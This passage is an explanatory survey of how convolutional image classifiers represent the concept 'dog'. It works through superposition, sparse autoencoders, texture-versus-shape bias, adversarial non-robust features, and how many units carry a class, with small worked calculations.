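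A car circuit in the same network shows how such mixing can arise. In a middle layer, mixed4c, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, and has no unit as specific to cars.

A strong response from one of these dog units may therefore mean that the picture contains a car. A later layer can still distinguish dogs from cars by comparing units. Suppose that units A and B respond equally to dogs and that only A also responds to cars. Then B measures the dog and A − B measures the car, so the car is represented by a direction across the two units, with no unit of its own.

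Olah and colleagues point out that the network had a clean car unit before it mixed that unit's signal with others. The mixing is surprising because the network had already separated cars from other objects. They suggest that it frees units for more important tasks and does little harm, because cars and dogs seldom appear together. The weights show that the signal spreads, but this explanation of why is a hypothesis, and the example is a single circuit.

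With two units and two features, A − B and B give the right answer in every picture, including one with both a dog and a car. This would not work with a third feature, because fixed weighted sums cannot recover three independent numbers from two.

### Three features in two units

Superposition gets around this limit by relying on the fact that most features are absent most of the time. Its starting point is that an activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions,

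h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ,

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. In a layer with m units, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another. If the angles may deviate slightly, the number of available directions grows exponentially with m. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere, so that the presence of one looks like a small amount of another.

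Elhage and colleagues studied this in a very small model. It compresses n features into m numbers and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant for each output. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Take three features, "dog", "car" and "lamp", and two units. If the three matter equally and are equally rare, the best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the dog, (−0.5, 0.87) for the car and (−0.5, −0.87) for the lamp. The dot product of any two is −0.5. With b = 0, the model recovers the following values:

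| In the picture | h | Weighted sums for dog, car, lamp | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Dog, car and lamp | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a dog is present, the other two features each get a value of −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the recovery is exact. When a dog and a car appear together, each subtracts 0.5 from the other, and the model recovers both at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the model recovers nothing.

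Whether sharing units reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always at strength 1. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving the dog and the car a unit each and ignoring the lamp produces an average squared error of p. For p = 0.01, the triangle's average error is 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01, so sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 66. For p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so sharing is slightly worse.

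Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when the model learned the directions in training. They gave it five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, and since ReLU alone does not remove positive interference, the model learned a slightly negative b to remove it. The same model without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

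This shows that training can produce superposition in a network with a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, where nobody knows the true list of features in advance.

### Which features share units

The toy model also suggests which features should share units with "dog". When Elhage and colleagues made two features mutually exclusive, the model tended to represent them in opposite directions. When they made features occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals, it tended to represent them at right angles. On this account, a dog's ears and fur should interfere very little with each other, and they should share units with features rarely seen near dogs. The car signal in InceptionV1's dog units fits this pattern.

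How often a feature appears in the training data also affects how a network represents it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Dogs are very common in ImageNet, so a network trained on it is likely to develop clean units for them. A network trained on photographs with fewer dogs might represent "dog" in units that also respond to other things. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 could therefore result as much from an unusual training set as from how convolutional networks work in general.

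*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this account. It shows that interference, which in the toy model is noise for ReLU to remove, can help when features are correlated. Suppose "fur" and "wet nose" share one number, with a weight of 0.71 each. When both are present, each feature's output is 0.5 from its own signal plus 0.5 from the other's, which gives the correct value of 1. The arrangement fails when a picture shows fur but no nose, because both outputs are then 0.5.

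To see whether training finds such solutions, Prieto and colleagues built a model that compresses and then recovers a list showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. When the list was compressed to 200 numbers, words with related meanings formed clusters, and "December" contributed to the recovery of "Christmas". With 800 numbers, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the training included weight decay, a common term that penalises large weights. Elhage and colleagues had also seen correlated features move side by side when there was no room to keep them at right angles, so the two accounts differ mostly in how typical this is. Prieto and colleagues worked with text, and pictures may have different correlations. But the parts of a dog occur together very often. If image networks use the same solution, the directions for "snout", "fur" and "floppy ear" would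 lie close together, and a single direction through the middle of the cluster would respond to all of them.

### Recovering directions with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions at odd angles to the units, studying one unit at a time will miss many of them. A sparse autoencoder searches for the directions without labels. It has a dictionary of N directions d₁ to d_N, usually several times as many as the layer has units, and learns to rewrite each activation vector using only a few of them. In the usual form, it first computes how active each dictionary entry is,

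fᵢ = relu(eᵢ · h + cᵢ),

and then reconstructs the activation vector as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N.

Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_N|d_N|).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. Multiplying each activity by the length |dᵢ| prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty simply by making the activities smaller and the directions longer. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description.

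*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times the size of the part of the layer under study. Gorton trained the dictionaries on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

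The curve detectors were the natural place to look because Olah and colleagues had studied them thoroughly and had described them as covering the full circle of orientations. Gorton tested units and dictionary entries on drawn curves of many angles and found some orientations that no single unit detected. Some entries closely matched the known curve units. Others detected the missing orientations, so the network did represent them, but only as combinations of units.

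The dictionary also split polysemantic units. Olah's team could not classify unit 44 in the second layer, and the autoencoder divided it into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and some more complex edge patterns. It also divided a unit in mixed3b that responded to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. The second case is more interesting for "dog" because it suggests that a unit people would label "fur edge" can carry two features that later layers may use separately.

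Gorton also tested how widely each feature spreads across the branches of InceptionV1, which has a separate branch for each filter size. Autoencoders trained on all branches together found features that spread across branches, although Gorton had at first expected each feature to stay in the branch that suited it best. In mixed3b, no feature lay entirely in the branch with 5×5 filters, and even the most concentrated had only about 80 percent of its positive weights there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. In a preliminary test on mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were even more spread out.

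These results are the best direct evidence from a convolutional network that some features are represented by a direction across many units but by no single unit. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic count. Most of the features described are edges, gradients and curves, which appear several layers before the features for dog heads, so it is still unclear whether "dog" itself is represented this way.

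### When the dictionary creates the features

An autoencoder always returns a list of directions, whether or not the network uses them. Gorton encountered this problem with unit 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder's dictionary split the unit mainly into three entries, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a flaw of the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger λ. As λ rose, the entry for both curves weakened and the other two strengthened. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on the choice of λ.

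A stronger penalty can also merge features that the network keeps separate. In the triangle above, a picture with a dog and a car gives h = (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with the three true directions reconstructs h with two entries, at a penalty of 2λ. But h has length 1, so a dictionary with an additional entry for "dog with car" can reconstruct it with that entry alone, at a penalty of λ. Six entries spaced 60 degrees apart can reconstruct h exactly, with a single entry, for every picture that has one or two of the features. Training would favor this dictionary, although half of its entries would be combinations that the network never stored as features.

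Similar arithmetic could leave a dictionary without a "dog" entry. Suppose that a layer represents every breed as a shared dog direction plus a breed direction at right angles to it, each of length 1, as in Hinton's scheme for the apes. A dictionary with a "dog" entry and an entry for each of the 118 breed directions has 119 entries, and the penalty for each dog is 2λ. A dictionary with a single combined entry for each breed has 118, and the penalty is 1.41λ, because the sum of the two directions has length √2. If the two parts always have the same strength, both dictionaries reconstruct the layer perfectly, so training favours the one without a "dog" entry. The layer still clearly represents "dog", because the weighted sum along the dog direction is 1 for every breed. In real networks, the strengths vary, which makes separate entries more useful. Even so, a missing entry is weak evidence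 that the network lacks a concept, and finding an entry that responds to dogs does not show that later layers use it.

### Mixed units without a shortage

Much of the case for superposition starts from polysemantic units, which have other possible causes. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that these units can form by accident, because of noise or training terms that favour sparse activity. The weights start out random, so one unit may happen to be the best starting point for two features, and training can then strengthen both. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 units, we would expect about five pairs to share a unit, even though at least 900 units would remain free.

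In the rotation test on AlexNet, far fewer concepts had a matching detector after the rotation, even though it added no features.

The difference affects how accurately "dog" can be read from a layer. If the layer has no more features than units and the features' directions are independent, a weighted sum of unit activations can recover each feature exactly, as A − B recovered the car. Under superposition, the recovery is only approximate and gets worse when features that share units appear together. The car circuit in InceptionV1 is compatible with both accounts. Counting the layer's features would help to decide between them, but the count has to come from the same activations whose structure is in dispute.

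Elhage and colleagues also say they have no settled definition of a feature. They provisionally define it as any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and they note that this is slightly circular. The definition also relies on single units, which the theory is supposed to replace with directions, because it counts a direction as a feature on the grounds that a larger network would have a unit for it.

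### Features that may not be directions

The direction view assumes that lengthening an activation vector makes the feature it represents stronger or more certain, without changing which feature it is. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) objects that this holds only in a linear network. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes relu(v · h − 1), where h is the activation vector. If v · h is 0.8, the unit is off. Doubling h keeps its direction but raises v · h to 1.6, so the unit turns on with a value of 0.6 and the network processes the input differently. The alternative is to divide the space of activations into regions, or polytopes, within which the same later units are on, and to treat these regions as the basic objects.

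The usual argument for directions is that a network can use them easily. Most of its computation is weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while reading a more complicated code would take several. Elhage and colleagues think that other codes are possible but generally inefficient. Their claim is only about how a layer represents a feature, so a feature such as "dog head" can have a direction in that layer and still be a very complicated function of the pixels.

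The view also has difficulty with features that need more than one coordinate. In the word model that Prieto and colleagues trained, the months of the year formed a ring, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. A position on the ring takes two coordinates, so no single direction represents the time of year. The orientation of a curve is also circular. If a layer stored it as a ring, researchers could place detectors every 10 degrees or every 5, and Gorton's additional curve detectors might be further points on one feature rather than features that others had missed.

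The pose of a dog's head could also be represented as a position on a ring. InceptionV1's separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads might then correspond to two points on that ring, and "dog head" would correspond to a plane in those layers, where the angle gives the pose. In the last step of the circuit, however, single units respond to heads facing either way, so by then the network has a direction for dog heads that does not depend on pose.

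## The view that networks rely on cues that merely accompany dogs

Much of the evidence for dog units and dog directions comes from ordinary photographs, in which dogs appear along with fur, wet noses and lawns. A unit that responds to fur will respond to most photographs of dogs, and so will a direction that combines all three cues. Sceptics therefore suspect that the network's signal for "dog" tracks only the texture of the coat, small patches such as an eye or a paw, or patterns too faint for people to see.

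### Telling a fur detector from a dog detector

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs, and that fur is visible in 95 of these and in 45 of the other 900. A unit that detects only fur would respond to 95 percent of the dog photographs and 5 percent of the others. It would look like a good dog detector, and testing it on more photographs of the same kind would not show that it detects only fur.

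Telling a fur detector from a dog detector requires images that show fur without a dog or a dog without fur. A fur detector responds to a fur coat but not to a porcelain dog, and a dog detector does the opposite. Researchers have separated cues by putting the texture of one object on the shape of another, removing one cue and leaving the rest, and limiting what a network can learn from.

Fur is a less clear case than a lawn because it is part of the dog, and people also use it to recognise dogs. A network's concept differs from ours if the network labels fur as "dog" when there is no dog, or fails to recognise a dog whose fur is hidden.

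### Labelling photographs from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNets, networks that cannot combine distant parts of a picture. BagNets replace many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so each value in the last convolutional layer depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear read-out computes class scores for every square, and the network averages them over the image. The average does not depend on where the squares are, so a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

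With squares 17 pixels wide, each about 0.6 percent of the image's area, the network placed the correct label among its top five for 80.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, which matches AlexNet. With squares 33 pixels wide, it did so for 87.6 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93 percent.

The class scores of single squares show which cues a BagNet uses. For animals, eyes and legs mattered, and the network mostly ignored backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer. But it often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of something greenish, because people in the photographs hold the fish up. A network that relied on fingers, which merely accompany the fish, would miss a tench in a pond.

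Brendel and Bethge also found signs that ordinary networks work similarly to BagNets. When they scrambled photographs with a method that keeps local textures but destroys the overall arrangement, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. They also found that the small patches that matter to a BagNet matter to ResNet-50. Covering the 100 squares that a BagNet rated most important, about 13 percent of the picture, lowered ResNet-50's probability for its leading class to 0.29 on average. Covering the squares chosen by the best of four methods that examine ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38.

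Deeper networks resembled BagNets less. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart affected the class score almost independently, while in deeper networks they interacted more. BagNets do well on ImageNet without learning how a dog's parts fit together, but other networks may learn this anyway, as the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 suggests. A 33-by-33-pixel patch can contain a whole eye or nose, so a network that relies on small patches does not necessarily rely on texture.

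### Elephant skin on a cat

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on texture or shape. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories that included dogs, and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. For the textures of man-made objects, they used pictures of many objects crowded together, such as bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly. They then used a style-transfer program to combine the shape in one picture with the texture of another, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin.

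Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9 percent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. These percentages exclude a substantial share of images, for which the answer matched neither cue. ResNet-50's top label for the cat was "Indian elephant".

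The researchers had also tested black silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. Those results are harder to interpret, since a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing simply because it looks so unlike the training images.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the texture bias came from the architecture or the training photographs by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved each object's shape, but its texture no longer predicted its label. A ResNet-50 trained on the redrawn pictures classified 81 percent of the conflict images by shape, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the original photographs. It also did well on ordinary photographs, with the correct label among its top five for 82.6 percent of them. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4 percent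 on the redrawn pictures by the same measure.

Tests with BagNets confirmed that repainting had removed local cues. A BagNet limited to squares 9 pixels wide reached 70.0 percent top-five accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0 percent when trained and tested on repainted ones.

Convolutional networks can learn shapes, but they can classify ImageNet photographs without doing so. Geirhos and colleagues call reliance on texture a shortcut, a term for a rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. A network that has learned to identify poodles by their curly fur will label ordinary poodles correctly but fail on a shaved one.

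### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful cues may have no name. Szegedy and colleagues, in the 2013 paper that compared units with random directions, also described adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give a wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that these changes alter real patterns in the photographs that help to predict the label. They offer this as an alternative to the explanation that the changes exploit accidental flaws in the network.

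They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to a picture x. Let y be 1 for dogs and −1 for everything else, and scale f so that its average is 0. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over all pictures. It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has changed every picture in the most harmful way within a small limit:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

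A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training depends only on how well a feature predicts the label, so it does not favour tails and ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on almost nothing else:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
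2. For each photograph, they chose a target label at random and changed the pixels slightly until the network gave that label.
3. They stored the changed photograph under the target label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unchanged photographs with the correct labels.

If the changes were meaningless, the new network should do no better than guessing. A harder version gave every class one fixed wrong label, so the visible content of the training pictures consistently predicted the wrong answer. The table shows percent accuracy on unchanged test photographs. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine.

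| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Changed, with random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Changed, with fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The "Dog" class in Restricted ImageNet combines ImageNet's 118 dog breeds. Restricted ImageNet's nine classes cover 203 of the original ones, so if the test set keeps ImageNet's proportions, 58 percent of it shows dogs. In that case, the network trained on random labels must have labelled at least 79 percent of the dogs correctly to reach 87.9 percent overall, even if it made no mistakes on other animals. Yet in its training pictures, the label "Dog" had almost nothing to do with whether a dog was visible. The changes to those pictures were also tiny, since the largest one allowed, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, would shift each value by less than 1 percent of the brightness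 range.

The experiment shows that invisible patterns can be enough to label most dogs, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on them when it can also use visible features such as eyes and snouts. Some adversarial examples also lack such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

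Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the invisible patterns are really features. They made one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set in four ways, three of which use no labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. They used linear probes to measure how well the classes could be read from the networks' representations. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust set kept at least 79 percent of the accuracy obtained with natural pictures, whichever training method was used. With the non-robust set, that share fell as low as 31 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This makes them a poor description of what a dog looks like, but a network that learns from labels can still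 rely on them.

These patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. A slight change to the pixels could then disrupt that response without changing how the nose looks to us. On this account, the network's cue is fragile, as the sceptic claims, but it is still related to dogs.

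### Why training favours the easier cue

When two cues both predict the label, training tends to favour the one that is easier to extract. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, could explain why networks use texture, fingers and invisible patterns as cues.

A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose a texture cue has strength 3 and a shape cue has strength 1, both always indicate the correct label, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its cue's strength times the remaining error, so after k units of training the weights are 3k and k. Texture then contributes 3 × 3k = 9k to the score and shape contributes 1 × k = k. Texture therefore has nine times the influence, although the cues are equally reliable. As the score grows, the error shrinks towards zero and both weights almost stop changing, so the imbalance remains.

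Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this in AlexNet and ResNet-50 with 100,000 artificial images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In the upper layers of untrained networks, colour was easiest to read with linear probes, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two of the cues each predicted perfectly. After training, one of the two cues was always much easier to read than the other. Colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture. In AlexNet, the less readable cue was sometimes harder to read than before training, although it predicted every label.

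Hermann and Lampinen also report that an easy but less reliable cue sometimes suppressed a harder, more reliable one. They tested this with lists of ones and zeros instead of images. A single weighted sum could extract the easy cue, while the hard cue required an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form of this reliance. When every cue predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the simplest one. The test shuffled either the simple cue or all the complex cues between images, then measured how well the network still separated two classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the complex cues left the score at 1.00, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to about 0.5. However, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias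 in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. Nobody can list all the cues in photographs and rank them by difficulty.

Simplicity bias does not by itself imply texture bias. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, shape was the easier cue, and the networks preferred it. Which cue is easiest depends on the images and on which cues can be decoded from the untrained network.

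A network cannot predict the dog labels from the crudest shortcuts, because fur alone does not distinguish a beagle from a timber wolf or another breed. But spots may be enough to identify a Dalmatian, and curls may be enough to identify a poodle. The simplest rules that fit all 118 dog labels could be a collection of such cues, with no signal common to all dogs.

### Removing one cue at a time

For several years, the conflict images were the standard evidence that convolutional networks prefer texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test favours that result. The style-transfer program spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks add up local evidence over all positions, so the texture contributes more evidence than the shape.

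ResNet-50's class score is an average of 49 local scores, so a cue's contribution depends on how much of the picture it covers. If an object fills 36 percent of the picture, roughly the ImageNet average, and the texture fills the whole picture, the evidence for the shape must be about 2.8 times as strong per position to equal the evidence for the texture. A network that responded equally strongly to both at each position would therefore usually classify the picture by its texture.

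Burgert and colleagues raise two further problems. The transferred "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline, so a network that relies on it may be using more than texture. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

The original study contains partial answers. In one control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks preferred texture less strongly in these images, as the objection predicts, but the researchers considered the images harder to interpret because texture and shape were less clearly separated. They also asked ten other people to ignore the shape and choose the texture. These people still often chose the shape, so the icons probably don't explain the whole human preference, although the same icons were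 on the screen.

A more basic criticism is that tests with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, but not how much its accuracy depends on either cue when they agree. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names. The table shows the percentage of accuracy that remained.

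| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned pictures | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

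The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80 percent of its accuracy with reduced texture, but only 28 percent when the small pieces were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. With modern training, the same architecture kept 62 percent after shuffling, so the reliance on local shape depends on training. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88 percent depended more on local shape than on texture. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes that relied unusually heavily on texture, so reliance on texture can differ between breeds.

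The comparison between texture and shape is slightly uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left 52 percent of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left only 18 percent of the shape. A stronger blur, which left 35 percent of the texture, produced broadly similar results in a second experiment, so the difference in strength probably does not explain the whole gap. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, which reduce accuracy considerably on their own. When Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of a shuffled 8×8 grid on unshuffled pictures, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 percent of its accuracy, compared with 7 percent when they shuffled the pieces.

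These results contradict the claim that ResNet-50 relies mostly on fur, but they fit the BagNet results well. The pieces of the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through many of the eyes, noses and paws that a BagNet with 33-pixel squares can use. The 3×3 grid leaves more of these parts whole, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83 percent of its accuracy when the picture was cut into those nine pieces. A network that recognises dogs by their noses and eyes uses real parts of the animal, but it may not check that the parts belong together.

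These experiments all measure the network's final label, which may not use everything its layers represent. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which shape was easier to decode than texture from the convolutional layers of a network trained on ImageNet. A dog direction v could be tested on the same kinds of images by computing v · h for a dog's outline filled with elephant skin and for a sheet of dog fur. If the fur gives the larger value, v is closer to a fur detector, even if it separates dogs from everything else in ordinary photographs.

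## Is "dog" carried by one unit or by many?

A unit can carry a concept in three senses. The concept is readable from the unit if photographs of dogs can be identified from the unit's response alone. The unit is exclusive to the concept if it responds only to dogs. The unit is necessary if the network cannot recognise dogs without it. Studies of single units that seem to contradict each other have often tested different senses.

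A unit's response can show whether an image contains a dog, be exclusive to dogs, or be needed to recognize them, and a unit can have one of these properties without the others. If ten units each respond to every dog and to nothing else, any one of them shows whether a dog is present, but removing one changes little because the other nine still respond to dogs. If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, the network may still miss many dogs without it.

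### How many units it takes to recognise a dog

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) looks in AlexNet for "grandmother cells", a neuroscience term for hypothetical brain cells that respond only to one's grandmother. The paper defines a grandmother cell for cats as a unit that fires strongly for all cats and for nothing else. Such a unit has high recall (it finds most of the cats) and high precision (most of the things it finds are cats). Average precision combines the two across all activation thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1.

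The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, which labels 20 kinds of object, including dogs. Agrawal and colleagues cropped each picture to the hand-drawn box around an object, which removed most of the background. They reduced each of the 256 activation maps in the fifth convolutional layer to its largest value, then tested each unit separately as a detector for each class. They found units resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, naming bicycles, people, cars and cats.

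Next, they trained a linear probe for each class on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and trained new probes on only the highest-ranked units. The table shows how many units a probe needed to reach 50 and 90 percent of the average precision achieved with all 256.

| Class | Units for 50 percent | Units for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
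| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Two units give half of the full performance on dogs, so this layer concentrates "dog" in fewer units than it does most other classes. Reaching 90 percent takes about 28 more. Cats needed even fewer units, although AlexNet's training labels include only five cat classes and 118 dog breeds, so the number of breeds doesn't obviously explain the concentration. These counts are upper limits, because ranking units by weight may not find the best set of a given size.

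Agrawal and colleagues ranked 256 units for each class. The top 50 units for one class overlapped little with the top 50 for another, although related classes were more likely to share some. Two sets of 50 picked at random would share about 20 percent of their units.

They also replaced every positive response with 1, left the zeros unchanged, and trained probes on the result. For the fifth layer, mean average precision over the 20 classes fell only from 65.6 to 60.8 percent. Most of the information about the class is therefore in which units are on, as in the patterns that Hinton and colleagues described, and much less is in how strongly each unit responds.

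### Fitting a direction to each concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) fitted a direction to labelled images for each concept, rather than choosing directions at random, and compared it with the best single unit. They used the same image collection as Network Dissection, the method that scores units against hand-drawn masks, and mainly studied AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

One of their two tasks was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a concept. It covered the 682 concepts for which the collection has outlines. Let aₖ be 1 where unit k exceeds its threshold, set at the top 0.5 percent of positions as in Network Dissection, and 0 elsewhere. The prediction at each position is

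M = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₅₆a₂₅₆), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The method marks a position as "dog" if M is greater than 0.5, that is, when the weights of the active units add up to more than zero. Suppose a snout unit has a weight of 1.2, a fur unit 0.8 and a carpet unit −1.5. The method marks a position as "dog" if the snout and fur units are active there, because their weights add up to 2.0, but not if the fur and carpet units are active, because the sum is then −0.7.

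Training uses images that contain the concept to adjust the weights and reduce the error at each pixel. Errors on the object count more when the object is usually small, because otherwise the method could get a low error by marking nothing. Fong and Vedaldi then measured the IoU between the predicted and hand-drawn masks on images held back from training. For the single-unit comparison, they chose the unit with the best IoU on the training images and tested it on the same held-back images.

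The other task was classification, which involves determining only whether a concept occurs somewhere in the image, and it covered 1,189 concepts. For this task, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each unit's activation over the image without a threshold, then fitted weights and a constant. To test smaller sets of units, they followed Agrawal's procedure of keeping the units with the largest weights and fitting new weights to them.

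The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| 4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a combination can always imitate a single unit by giving every other unit a weight of zero. With perfect training, it would never score lower than the single unit on the training images. The size of the gain is better evidence. On average, combinations scored two to four times as high as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without labels, for instance by predicting sounds or tracking objects. Training with labels seems to concentrate concepts in single units, though not completely.

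The combination's failures are mostly due to how its weights were fitted. In segmentation, it did worse than a single unit on 24.3 percent of the concepts in the fifth layer. Fong and Vedaldi found that these concepts typically either had only 10 to 100 training images, so the weights overfitted, or covered less than 1 percent of the picture, which made training unstable. In classification, 103 of the 133 concepts on which the combination failed in the fifth layer appeared in at most 20 training images. Dogs are neither rare nor tiny in photographs, so these problems should matter little for them.

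The number of units a combination needs depends on the task and the kind of concept. In segmentation, performance peaked at about 16 units for objects, at 8 for materials and object parts, and at 128 for colours. In classification, performance stopped improving by about 50 units for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. These figures are averages over many concepts, but they are of the same order of magnitude as the 30 units that Agrawal and colleagues report for dogs.

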